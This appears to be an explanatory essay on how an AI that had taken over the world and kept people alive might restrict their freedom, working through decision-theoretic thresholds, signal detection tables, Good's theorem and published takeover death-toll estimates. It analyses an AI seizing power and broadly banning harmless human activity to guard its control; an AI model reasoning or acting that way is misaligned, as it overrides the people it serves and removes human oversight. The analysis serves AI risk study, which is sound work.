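# Why an AI that ruled over people might restrict them broadly even if it could monitor them precisely

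## An AI that keeps people alive but does not value their freedom

In an AI takeover, AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, so that no government, company or army can overrule them. AI safety researchers have argued for years about whether people would survive one. They have written much less about how the survivors would live, including whether the AI would let them travel, do research, build machines or meet in private, and how it would decide.

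One answer supposes that the AI has some reason to keep people alive but gives no weight to their freedom. It could lose a great deal by permitting something that turns out to threaten its control, but it loses nothing by forbidding something harmless, even though people do. Such an AI seems to have every reason to restrict people broadly. It is harder to show that this would still be true if the AI could examine any activity and judge it correctly.

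A *custodian AI* is an AI that holds effectively all power and keeps people alive under its control. It is *indifferent to freedom* if it places no value on what people are free to do, whatever its reason for keeping them. Such an AI can make two kinds of mistake: allowing a dangerous activity (a *missed threat*), which causes it a loss L, and forbidding a harmless one (a *false alarm*), which causes it a loss c. Neither L nor c includes what people lose.

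The warden of a student residence can make two kinds of mistake about portable heaters. A warden who lets a student keep a heater with frayed wiring that then starts a fire has missed a threat, and has to deal with the fire. A warden who takes away a safe heater has raised a false alarm, but only the student suffers from the cold. Testing every heater and removing only the faulty ones would be *targeted restriction*, which means forbidding only the particular acts that someone has found dangerous. Forbidding all portable heaters is a *blanket ban*, which covers a whole category without checking each member. The safe heaters removed under the ban are its *safety margin*, the probably harmless things that the warden forbids so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A warden who tests each heater but removes any that seems slightly doubtful also has a safety margin, but a smaller one.

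### What forecasters expect after a takeover

The custodian AI is one of many imagined futures. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In "Zookeeper", an omnipotent AI keeps some people around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, has the sole goal of preventing the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. People have plenty of helper robots slightly less intelligent than themselves, and some become cyborgs, but technological progress stops for good. In "Conquerors", the AI decides that people are a threat, a nuisance or a waste of resources, and gets rid of them.

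A custodian AI falls somewhere between the Zookeeper and the Gatekeeper. Like the Gatekeeper, it is concerned about a second superintelligence, but it has not been told to interfere as little as necessary, the instruction that protects people's freedom in Tegmark's scenario. Even with that instruction, the Gatekeeper permanently holds back a whole civilisation's technology.

Conn's summary gives no probabilities for the twelve futures. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have about a 25% chance of causing literal human extinction and would, on average, kill about half of the people now living. Extinction accounts for 25 percentage points of that average. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 points.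 The biggest cause in this estimate is industrial expansion, with AIs building so fast that they boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere and people die as a by-product. Killing during the takeover comes next, and an active wish to kill people contributes little.

Greenblatt called these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the numbers are guesses. Still, they imply a three-in-four chance that some people survive the takeover. Those people would have no power, and the estimates don't cover how much freedom they would have. Greenblatt has since become a little gloomier. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he put the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something about as bad to them, at perhaps 35%, and the chance of effective extinction at perhaps 25%.

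The main estimate from 2026 differs more in how it spreads probability across possible death tolls. Replying to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, John-Clark Levin estimated that an AI takeover would kill about 89% of people in expectation, but he thinks a death toll in the middle of the range is very unlikely. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and either they would beat the AI early or it would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board.

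Levin's overall forecast includes futures in which people stay in charge, since it is not conditional on takeover. Levin assigns 63% to a superintelligence killing fewer than 1% of people, 8% to it killing between 1% and 99%, and 29% to either extinction or a tiny fraction of people alive in "zoo-like conditions of total disempowerment". Grouping the zoo with extinction makes sense for counting deaths, but it means we can't tell from the 29% how likely a custodian AI is. Levin's reasoning suggests that any population such an AI kept would be small.

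The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, similarly combines the outcomes. It asked attendees of an invitation-only summit for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median of 59 answers was 25% and the mean 34%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, in which people live on without power. Critics objected in the comments that the guest list favoured one school of thought. Buck Shlegeris commented that he puts AI takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt about the deaths that would follow, though the two are colleagues, so his view is hardly independent.

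### Why it would keep people at all

Greenblatt holds that if AIs had effectively all power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die. If so, an AI that ruled over people would need some reason to preserve them. The argument that it would restrict them broadly also depends on that reason not extending to their freedom. It is unclear whether an AI would care enough to keep people alive but not care at all how they live.

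Greenblatt's estimates suggest that it is at least possible for an AI to keep people alive without valuing their freedom. Keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very weak motive could be enough. How much the AI gives up depends on what it preserves. It gives up the most by leaving the Earth intact, less by keeping people's bodies alive, and perhaps a trillionth of its resources by keeping people only as uploads (computer emulations of their brains). An AI with only a weak motive might therefore destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. Greenblatt does not estimate what the AI would give up by letting people live freely. It would presumably be more, since free people take up more room and materials, and someone has to deal with what they do with them.

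Greenblatt gives two possible reasons an AI might keep people alive. It might care a little about them itself, or others might offer it something in return for keeping them alive. Those others could be aliens that it meets later, or parties that it can never contact but can bargain with by predicting their behaviour, which decision theorists call acausal trade. Either motive could lead the AI to keep people alive without valuing their freedom, just as a farmer has good reason to keep cows alive but not to let them roam. A commenter on the notes said that many of those who would trade for people's survival might want to give them "a pretty nice zoo" designed partly for other purposes, and that some might prefer to keep people in stasis as a pristine copy.

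Greenblatt disagreed. He expects much of the effort to keep people alive to come from a wish to satisfy people's own, undistorted preferences. If he is right, AIs that keep people alive will tend to care what people want, and fewer of them will be indifferent to freedom than the survival figures suggest. Both sides rely mostly on intuitions about what kinds of caring are natural, so the premise is best read as a supposition. Some AIs that preserve people would value their freedom, and the argument concerns those that would not.

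Greenblatt and a critic of his notes also disagree about whether an AI that cared only slightly about people would keep any of them alive. The critic described a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who buys only peaches rather than spending 1% of the budget on apples. An AI that valued people slightly might likewise use every planet, including Earth, for something it valued more. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, a willingness to make small sacrifices when particular decisions come up. Even fairly utilitarian people, he said, probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Still, he gave only about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep people alive. He was more hopeful about trade, at about 75%, provided that the AIs care about such trade and nobody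 offers more for another outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts extinction, expect that an AI would neither find people useful nor care about them in particular. On the book's website, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn’t AI keep us around?* recalls that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, once cars had arrived. Horses still exist because a few are useful or because somebody likes them. A companion page, *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, says, "Happy, healthy, free people aren’t the most efficient solution to almost any problem." Yudkowsky and Soares mean this as a reason to expect no survivors. It is also a reason to doubt that any survivors would be free, because an AI that did find some use for people would seldom need them to be free.

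### What it could fear from people

An AI that has already won could still have a reason to guard against people. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the usual one, which is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another. People might stand no chance against the first AI on their own, but a *rival superintelligence*, a second AI far more capable than people, could in principle challenge it. Soares concludes that the AI would find it easier to remove people than to guard against them indefinitely. The same danger would give a custodian AI, which has some reason to keep people, a motive to control them.

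A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that an AI only a little smarter than humanity as a whole would also have to guard against missiles and sabotage. Those threats shrink as the AI pulls ahead, because they depend on people's own abilities. A rival superintelligence would be a more lasting threat because of what it might become after people switched it on, though it would start with very little. One reply to Soares held that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use trivial resources to make serious trouble from people extremely unlikely. The size and likelihood of L therefore depend on how far ahead the custodian AI is and how quickly a newcomer could catch up.

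Fear of a rival could also lead the AI to restrict much of ordinary life. Building a rival would require computers, electricity, mathematics and people who talk to one another, and people use all of these for nearly everything else they do. If the AI feared only missiles, it could take them away and leave most of life alone.

A machine might instead restrict people for their own safety, as in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947). Small black robots called humanoids arrive in a town with a directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They offer their services for free, replace the police officers and bank tellers, and soon run everything. They forbid any behaviour that might endanger the person doing it. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy. The main character, a seller of older and simpler robots, ends the story sitting with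 folded hands because he has nothing left to do.

Life under a custodian AI might feel much like life under the humanoids, but the AI would forbid different things. The humanoids guard people from harm, so they have reason to stop a mountaineer but little reason to stop someone doing algebra at a desk. The custodian AI guards itself, so it might restrict the algebra but would have no reason to stop the mountaineer. The humanoids also resort to surgery because they treat human misery as a failure in their work, which an AI indifferent to freedom would not. Greenblatt's definition of death includes changing people drastically without their informed consent, so he would count many of the humanoids' patients as dead. The custodian AI considered here leaves people's minds as they are and limits what they do.

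People disagree about how much such an AI would forbid. Some think it would ban whole categories of activity, including the harmless activities in them, because L is large and c is zero or close to it. Others think that an AI that reasoned this way about activities would reason the same way about people, and would confine them or remove them altogether. Those who expect targeted restriction answer that an AI so far ahead of people could monitor them with little effort, stop the few acts that endangered it, and have no reason to restrict the rest.

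## The case for broad margins when one error is costly and the other is free

The argument for broad restriction is easiest to make about an AI that cannot be sure which activities are dangerous. Suppose someone wants to build a computer at home, and let p be the chance that the computer would help to create a rival superintelligence. If the AI allows the project, it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. If it forbids the project, it loses c whenever the computer would have been harmless, which is (1 − p)c on average. Forbidding costs the AI less when

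pL > (1 − p)c, or equivalently p > c/(c + L).

The AI does better to forbid anything whose probability of being dangerous is above the threshold c/(c + L), and to allow the rest. Only the ratio of L to c matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be one half, and the AI would forbid only what was more likely than not to be dangerous.

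If c is 1 and L is 1,000,000, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000,001. Suppose the home computer has one chance in 100,000 of being dangerous. The AI would lose 10 on average by allowing it and just under 1 by forbidding it, so the AI forbids it. Over 100,000 such projects, the AI would typically forbid 99,999 harmless ones, its safety margin, to stop a single dangerous one. It would lose about 100,000 instead of the 1,000,000 it would lose by allowing them all. If a project had only one chance in ten million of being dangerous, the AI would lose just 0.1 on average by allowing it, and so would allow it.

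The threshold shrinks with c. It is about one in a billion at c = 0.001 and zero at c = 0. When c is zero, the AI gains by forbidding anything that has any chance of being dangerous, even if L is small. A careful reasoner can seldom rule out a danger completely, so such an AI would forbid almost everything.

Most of this depends on the AI's indifference to freedom. If it cared a little about the disappointed hobbyist, enough to raise c from 1 to 1,000, the threshold would rise to about one in a thousand. The AI would then allow the same home computer, because the expected loss from forbidding it would be about a hundred times the expected loss from allowing it.

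### How a detector's cut-off moves

The AI would have to estimate p from evidence that might be ambiguous. Signal detection theory describes how to make yes-or-no decisions from such evidence. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates it with a test for glaucoma that measures pressure inside the eye. In its made-up figures, healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who treats every reading of 30 or more as glaucoma will miss some disease and alarm some healthy patients. Lowering the cut-off to 20 catches more disease but alarms more healthy people, and raising it does the reverse.

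A better test would reduce the overlap between the two ranges, but in most real problems some overlap remains, so somebody still has to choose a cut-off. Scurich (2022), reporting on algorithms that help decide whom to put on a no-fly list, assumes that the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

The best cut-off depends on how rare the danger is and on what each error costs. The usual way to express it is as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing this evidence if the activity is dangerous, divided by the probability of seeing it if the activity is harmless. Kaplow (2024) traces tests based on this ratio to the statisticians Neyman and Pearson in 1933, and notes that they are much more familiar in medicine, business and government than in law. Swets and colleagues give a general formula for the best cut-off. If correct decisions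 neither cost nor earn anything, it reduces to this: forbid when the likelihood ratio is greater than

(harmless activities per dangerous one) × (c/L).

This cut-off is equivalent to the earlier threshold. An activity exactly at the cut-off has a c/(c + L) probability of being dangerous, once the AI has combined the evidence with how rare dangerous activities are.

The table below shows how the cut-off changes with the cost ratio, given a thousand harmless activities for every dangerous one. It uses the equations in Locke and Robinson (2021), *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, which assume that the evidence from harmless and dangerous activities follows two bell curves of equal width. The detector's sensitivity, d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. Shown one dangerous activity and one harmless one, the weaker detector (d′ = 2) would pick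 out the dangerous one about 92% of the time, and the sharper detector (d′ = 4) would do so 99.8% of the time. On the same measure, Swets and colleagues put the two best of three early blood tests for HIV at 97%. A hit is a dangerous activity that the AI forbids.

| L/c | Weaker detector: hits | Weaker detector: false alarms | Sharper detector: hits | Sharper detector: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
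| 1 | 0.7% | 0.0004% | 61% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 44% | 1.6% | 92% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 16% | 98% | 2.3% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 56% | 99.5% | 7.7% |
| 100,000 | 99.95% | 90% | 99.92% | 20% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9996% | 99.3% | 99.99% | 39% |

If missing a threat is only as bad as forbidding a harmless activity, an AI with the weaker detector should allow nearly everything, including more than 99% of the dangerous activities, because almost every alarm would be false. If missing a threat is a million times as bad, the same AI with the same detector should forbid 993 of every 1,000 harmless activities.

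A sharper detector helps people a great deal, but at the highest cost ratio the AI still forbids about two in five of the harmless things they do. It would need a d′ of about 6.7 to bring that below 1%. Locke and Robinson found the same pattern in their own example, where the best bias shrinks as the observer becomes more sensitive, but some bias remains worthwhile even at extremely high sensitivity. As c approaches zero, the share of harmless activities that the AI forbids approaches 100% for any detector whose two curves overlap. These figures are only a rough guide, because the extreme cost ratios put the cut-off far out in the tails of the curves, where real evidence is least likely to follow a bell curve.

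McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, point out that small differences between L and c account for most of the fall in the threshold. The threshold falls from 50% to 10% as L/c rises from 1 to 9, and no further increase can lower it by more than another ten points. But if dangerous activities were rare, an AI would not restrict people broadly when L was only modestly larger than c, because most of what people do is far less than 10% likely to threaten a superintelligence. The AI would start to forbid ordinary activities only when the threshold had fallen much lower. In the table, when one activity in a thousand is dangerous, an AI with an L/c of 100 still permits more than 98% of harmless activities.

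Rarity also usually stops human inspectors from being this cautious. Swets and colleagues describe a detector for plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. It would have caught 95% of bombs and wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless bags. But bombs are so rare that analysts expected 5 million false alarms for every bomb found. By the threshold rule, searching all the flagged bags would be worthwhile only if missing a bomb were more than 5 million times as bad as a needless search. An airport has to pay for the searches and deal with the passengers, but an AI that lost nothing from false alarms would have no such reason to stop.

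The same paper gives an example of how the best cut-off depends on who or what a false alarm harms. Laboratories first used HIV tests to screen donated blood, where a false alarm meant throwing away a pint of clean blood. When doctors later used the tests to diagnose people, the cut-offs stayed the same, although a false alarm now meant further tests for somebody who was not infected. Swets and colleagues thought this difference called for different cut-offs. An AI indifferent to freedom would ban harmless activities as readily as the laboratories discarded clean blood.

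People often adjust their cut-offs less than they should, so an AI that calculated its cut-off exactly might choose a more extreme one than most people would expect. Locke and Robinson reanalysed an experiment in which people listened to tones and judged whether each was high or low. They earned four times as much for correctly naming a high tone, so "high" was the better answer in doubtful cases. For listeners this sensitive, the most profitable cut-off was 0.4 standard deviations from the neutral point. The comparison group moved theirs by only 0.13 on average, and people with anxiety or low mood did not move theirs in the profitable direction at all. Locke and Robinson note that healthy people commonly adjust too little.

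### The same threshold in courts and in animals

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" (1968). He argued that a jury's verdict should depend on how bad it would be to convict an innocent person and how bad it would be to acquit a guilty one. According to *Session 13*, lecture notes on his article from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012), his rule is to convict if the probability of guilt is greater than 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This equals Di/(Di + Dg), which is the custodian AI's threshold with Di in place of c and Dg in place of L.

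If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the jury should be about 91% sure before it convicts. In a civil case, where a mistake in either direction may be about equally bad, it needs to be just over 50% sure, which fits the usual standard of "preponderance of the evidence". Criminal courts require stronger proof because they care what happens to innocent people. If they gave no weight to the harm of convicting an innocent person, then by the same formula they would convict anyone who might conceivably be guilty.

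Some people object to courts reasoning like this. Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that mathematical methods conflict too much with other important values to be used generally in trials. Another concern, in the MIT notes, is that this kind of calculation, made case by case, could favour convicting someone the court knows to be innocent. These are good reasons for a court to be cautious, but they would not protect people living under a custodian AI, which would have no such values to weigh against the calculation.

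Biologists use the same reasoning to explain why animals often react to dangers that are not there. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, imagines an animal that hears a noise which might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, and staying when there is a lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If running gives complete protection, the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1%. Nesse concludes that 99% of its flights will be false alarms but still normal. Strictly, the 99% applies only to noises at the threshold, since louder or closer noises are more likely to be lions.

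Nesse's threshold looks slightly different from c/(c + L) because running uses 100 calories whether or not the lion is real. If the animal misses a real lion, it therefore loses only 9,900 calories more than if it had run, and the two formulas agree exactly when L is 9,900 and c is 100. The same correction applies to a custodian AI that must use resources to enforce every ban, including the justified ones, but it makes almost no difference when L is much larger than c.

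Nesse adds that better information can reduce false alarms without making the animal less safe. This is also the best hope for people under a custodian AI, and the table partly supports it. But an AI that loses nothing from false alarms lacks the animal's reason to use the information, which is that each unnecessary flight burns calories.

### Believing that something is harmless and forbidding it anyway

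Psychologists make a related argument about human judgment called error management theory, which applies signal detection theory to the evolution of the mind. They argue that if one kind of mistake was consistently more harmful than the other during our evolution, natural selection should have biased us towards the less harmful one. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, give the example of a shape in the grass that could be a snake or a stick. They calculate that if there are nine sticks for every snake, and treating a snake as a stick is 50 times as harmful as the reverse, a person should respond as if to a snake even when the evidence fits a stick more than five times better. Because sticks are also nine times as common, the shape is then about fifty times as likely to be a stick as a snake.

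Haselton and Nettle describe this as adopting the belief that there is a snake, by which they mean "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". McKay and Efferson object that this confuses a bias in behaviour with a bias in belief. Someone can step around the shape while knowing that it is almost certainly a stick. The serious harm a bite would do is enough to explain the detour, without supposing that the walker has misjudged the odds.

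Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, illustrate the difference with a bet that offers a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $1. A sensible person takes the bet but expects to lose the dollar. The paper also reports an experiment that tested the two kinds of bias against each other by asking 670 people to guess whether a hidden state was red or blue. Blue was twice as likely, and each person received a private clue that was right 60% of the time. In some sessions, a wrong guess cost twice as much when the state was red as when it was blue. In some sessions, the instructions described the results of the red state as rewards and punishments, to activate a supposed human tendency to see hidden agents behind events.

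Increasing the loss for missing red made people guess red much more often. The talk of rewards and punishments had no detectable effect, but this is weak evidence because a few words on a screen may not have triggered the bias. The result for red shows that people will often choose the answer they think is less likely if wrongly choosing the other would bring a larger loss, even when nothing has distorted their beliefs.

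McKay and Efferson allow that distorted beliefs could sometimes be useful, but only if something prevents accurate ones, such as the brainpower they would require. A superintelligence would be much less limited by brainpower, and would have good reason to keep its beliefs accurate because it would use them for more than one decision. An AI that convinced itself that every home computer was dangerous would misjudge where to send its inspectors. It would do better to forbid all home computers while still believing that 99,999 in 100,000 are harmless.

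This makes a custodian AI different from a paranoid human ruler. *Sharing conspiracy theories and staying in power* (2026) sets out the hypothesis that people evolved to overestimate how often others are conspiring against them, since failing to notice a real conspiracy could be fatal. A ruler who bans public meetings because of this tendency is making a mistake that evidence might correct. The custodian AI could agree that home computers are almost always harmless and still keep the ban, because it already has the facts right. It would lift the ban only if people reduced the risk from one in 100,000 to less than one in a million, or made the ban disadvantageous to the AI.

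### What the rule assumes

The arithmetic treats L as a fixed amount that the AI loses every time it misses a threat. But if the loss is its control over the world, for example to a rival superintelligence, the AI can lose that only once. If there were many serious threats, stopping any one of them would therefore be worth somewhat less than L, because another might succeed anyway. L itself would be smaller if the AI could catch a missed threat before it did much damage, as those who expect targeted restriction believe it could.

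The rule also considers each decision separately, and biologists have found cases where this gives the wrong answer. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) uses mathematical and computer models to show that prey can do better by reacting less to signs of danger when predators are more common, the opposite of the standard result. This can happen when the danger will persist into later decisions. An animal that fled from every rustle in a place full of predators would never get to eat, so each false alarm does it more harm the more of them it has. For a custodian AI, this matters only if a single false alarm does it some harm, because otherwise a million would do it none.

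The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that c is close to zero, and a later section discusses whether that is true. Even with a small c, the AI would allow much of ordinary life. If c were 1 and L were 1,000,000, it would have no reason to forbid a choir practice with a one-in-a-billion chance of threatening it. It would forbid nearly everything only if c were much closer to zero, L were much larger, or it thought that nearly everything people did carried more risk than that.

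Finally, the rule gives the AI only two choices, to allow an activity or to forbid it. A jury has much the same limit, since it cannot find someone guilty in proportion to the evidence. Doctors can usually test the patient first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) includes this option, which replaces the single threshold with two. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the higher one. An AI that could inspect the home computer before deciding would have the same third choice.

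## Why even a perfect monitor might ban whole categories

If the AI inspected the home computer before deciding, it would use up some resources or time. The *evaluation cost*, k, is the amount it uses to find out whether an activity is dangerous. A *perfect monitor* is an observer that correctly classifies every activity it evaluates, but each evaluation still uses resources and takes time.

The AI in the previous section kept a safety margin, forbidding some harmless things only because it could not tell which ones they were. An AI with a perfect monitor could find out, but it might have no reason to. The comparison below examines that question with standard decision theory. This application is new and does not come from published work on AI takeover.

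### Allowing, forbidding or checking

The AI now has three choices. Allowing an activity unchecked still costs it pL on average, and forbidding it still costs (1 − p)c. If the AI checks first, it pays k and then loses nothing more, because it forbids the activity if it is dangerous and allows it if it is harmless. Forbidding is therefore better than checking when

(1 − p)c < k.

L cancels out because forbidding and checking would both stop the threat, so the severity of the threat doesn't affect the choice between them. High stakes give the AI a reason not to allow things unchecked. It will then check rather than forbid if it values the harmless activity more than the resources needed to check. Most of what people do is very unlikely to be dangerous, so 1 − p is close to 1 and the AI is in effect comparing c with k.

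The table shows the AI's average losses for the home computer, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, if each check counts as a loss of 0.5.

| L | c | Allow unchecked | Forbid unchecked | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | Allow |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | Check |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | Check |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | Forbid |
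| 1,000,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | Forbid |

Raising L from a million to a billion doesn't change what the AI should do, but lowering c from 1 to 0.1 means the hobbyist loses the computer.

Like the doctors with a test available, the AI has a lower threshold, k/L, and an upper one, 1 − k/c. In the second row of the table, it would allow anything with less than one chance in two million of being dangerous, forbid anything more likely than not to be dangerous, and check everything else. This leaves people a good deal of freedom. But the range in which the AI checks shrinks as k rises, and disappears when k reaches cL/(c + L), which is only slightly less than c when L is large. Beyond that point, the AI checks nothing and uses the single threshold from the previous section.

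When c is less than k, the AI can prefer forbidding an activity to checking it, without estimating p. If the activity is dangerous, the AI loses nothing by forbidding it and k by checking it. If the activity is harmless, the AI loses c by forbidding it, which is less than the k it would lose by checking. An AI that distrusted its own estimates, or was unusually averse to risk, would make the same choice.

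### When the AI loses nothing by forbidding

If c is zero, any positive k favours the ban, however small. Suppose the warden of the student residence could tell whether a heater was safe by glancing at a dial, but did not care at all whether the students were cold. The warden would have no reason to check the dial instead of banning all heaters. In the same way, a custodian AI could have a perfect monitor that took almost no effort to use and still leave it switched off.

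The AI's preference for banning without checking is very weak in such a case, though. If a check uses up a billionth of a unit, the AI is only a billionth of a unit better off without it, and any reason to check worth slightly more than that would change its decision. For the AI to check, c has to be smaller than k, which may itself be tiny, so a small c is not always enough. A motive as weak as the one that might lead the AI to keep people alive could therefore be enough to make it check, if that motive extended to what people do.

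If c and k are both zero, forbidding and checking are equally good for the AI. The argument then shows that a ban is permissible, but we can't infer how likely one is, because decision theory has no rule for choosing between equally good options. The AI might repeat whatever it did last time. So anyone who predicts that an AI with a perfect monitor would ban whole categories has to show that k is greater than zero or find another disadvantage of checking.

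One such thing is the chance of a mistake. Suppose that evaluation is not quite perfect and misses a share m of the threats. An AI that checks now loses k + pmL on average, so forbidding is better when, roughly,

(1 − p)c < k + pmL.

The condition is only rough because a real monitor would also forbid some harmless things by mistake, which would make checking slightly worse.

The stakes now matter again. With c at 1, L at a million and k at 0.5, the AI should ban the home computer if its checks would miss more than about 5% of dangerous projects. If L is a billion, that threshold falls to about one in 20,000. If c and k are both zero, any m above zero makes the ban strictly better.

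The AI could reduce m by checking more than once. If each check used up 0.1 units and missed 5% of threats, the AI's average total loss in the million-unit case would be 0.6 units with one check. With two, it would be about 0.23, as long as the second check did not tend to miss the same threats as the first. But it often would, since a project disguised well enough to pass one inspection may well pass another of the same kind.

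### What a verdict is worth

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent who can make a free observation before choosing never expects to do worse by making it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and shows that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a closely related argument in 1931. The theorem might seem to show that the AI should check whenever checking is free.

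The proof compares an agent who doesn't look, and so must pick one act whatever the truth turns out to be, with an agent who looks first and can pick the best act for each possible result. The agent who looks can also pick the same act every time, so it has every option the other agent has, and usually some better ones.

Looking does not help, however, when nothing a person could find would change their decision. Hosiasson imagined a playing card lying face down. It has a 3 in 13 chance, or about 23%, of being a jack, queen or king. A closer look shows a mark on its back, and only 20% of marked cards are jacks, queens or kings. Someone offered an even-money bet that the card is one of these should refuse both before and after seeing the mark, even though the mark gives them a better estimate of the probability.

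This is the position of a custodian AI for which c is zero. If a check showed that the home computer was dangerous, the AI would forbid it, and if the check showed that it was harmless, forbidding it would still be as good as anything else the AI could do. This case fits the exception to Good's theorem, because the proof requires only that one act be among the best whatever the result. Torsell describes the exception slightly too narrowly for this case, as one in which the set of best acts is the same for every result. Here the sets differ, because allowing the computer is equally good if the check shows that it is harmless.

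Decision analysts often measure the value of information as the most someone should pay for it, an approach associated with Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example in which a company department can take a certain $1,000 or accept a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. A department that cared only about its average takings would gamble, and would expect $1,600. If it could learn the outcome in advance, it would take the $1,000 whenever the gamble was going to lose, and would expect $1,900. It should therefore pay up to $300 for the information.

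The same calculation shows how much a perfect verdict would be worth to a custodian AI. Without the verdict, the AI would choose between allowing and forbidding by which has the smaller expected loss, so it would expect to lose the smaller of pL and (1 − p)c. With the verdict, it would lose nothing. The verdict is therefore worth the smaller of those two amounts, which is never more than c. For the home computer, with c at 1 and L at a million, it is worth just under 1. If L were a trillion, it would still be worth just under 1, because an AI without the verdict would forbid the computer.

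These sums assume that the AI is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a certain loss of 1 as equal to a one-in-ten chance of losing 10. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* shows that, for agents that are not risk-neutral, the price worth paying for information and the expected benefit of using it can rank the same sources differently across separate decisions. A risk-averse AI with a limited number of inspectors would therefore find it harder to decide where to send them, but it would still have no reason to send them anywhere that c was less than k.

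### When looking does harm

Good's theorem also assumes that looking does not change anything that matters to the decision. Skyrms illustrates this in *The Value of Knowledge* with a film in which the comedian Lou Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. He lights it beforehand to make sure it is dry, which uses it up.

A custodian AI might have no safe way to test whether a computer program could grow into a rival superintelligence. The surest way to find out what the program would do might be to run it, but if the AI's safeguards were inadequate, the test could release the rival it was meant to detect. Like the risk of missing a dangerous program, this risk would be a reason to ban such programs instead of checking each one, even if checking took no time or resources.

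The theorem also requires the agent to respond sensibly to what it learns. Skyrms imagines a captor who is about to put a worm in a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner would do better not to run the experiment. It is hard to say how far this applies to an AI, but if people had written a message or program to manipulate its reader, the AI might be safer destroying it without reading it. The danger is probably small if the custodian AI is far more capable than anyone who could write such a thing.

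Some agents would refuse free information even when looking was safe. In evidential decision theory, an agent judges an act partly by what it would indicate about the world, even if the act would change nothing. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem fails under this theory, using a variation on Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. The experimenter has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box. Otherwise, she has left it empty.

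An evidential player would presumably refuse a free look inside the closed box. After looking, the player would take both boxes whatever was there, which would be a sign that the closed box was empty. This reason to refuse free information would matter for a custodian AI only if somebody could predict its choices well, and the people under its control probably could not.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim, and his *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* traces the problem to the proof's assumptions. For a custodian AI, these exceptions matter less than the ordinary case, in which the theorem holds but still gives the AI no reason to check. The theorem guarantees only that free information won't make the AI's expected outcome worse. The information may not improve it either, and it isn't free once k is above zero.

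### One rule for a million activities

Another advantage of a ban is that it lets the AI decide about many similar activities at once. Suppose a category contains a million activities, only one of which is dangerous. Checking an activity takes 0.001 units of the AI's resources, and making a rule takes 1 unit. Checking every activity would then take 1,000 units, while banning the whole category would take 1 if c is zero.

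The result is very different if the AI loses even a little from each false alarm. If c is 0.01, the AI loses about 10,000 from the ban, because the ban forbids 999,999 harmless activities. Checking every activity would lose it a tenth as much. The two losses are equal when c is about 0.001, the loss from a single check. An AI that knew there was exactly one threat could stop checking when it found it. It would then lose about 500 on average, so checking would become worthwhile at half that value of c.

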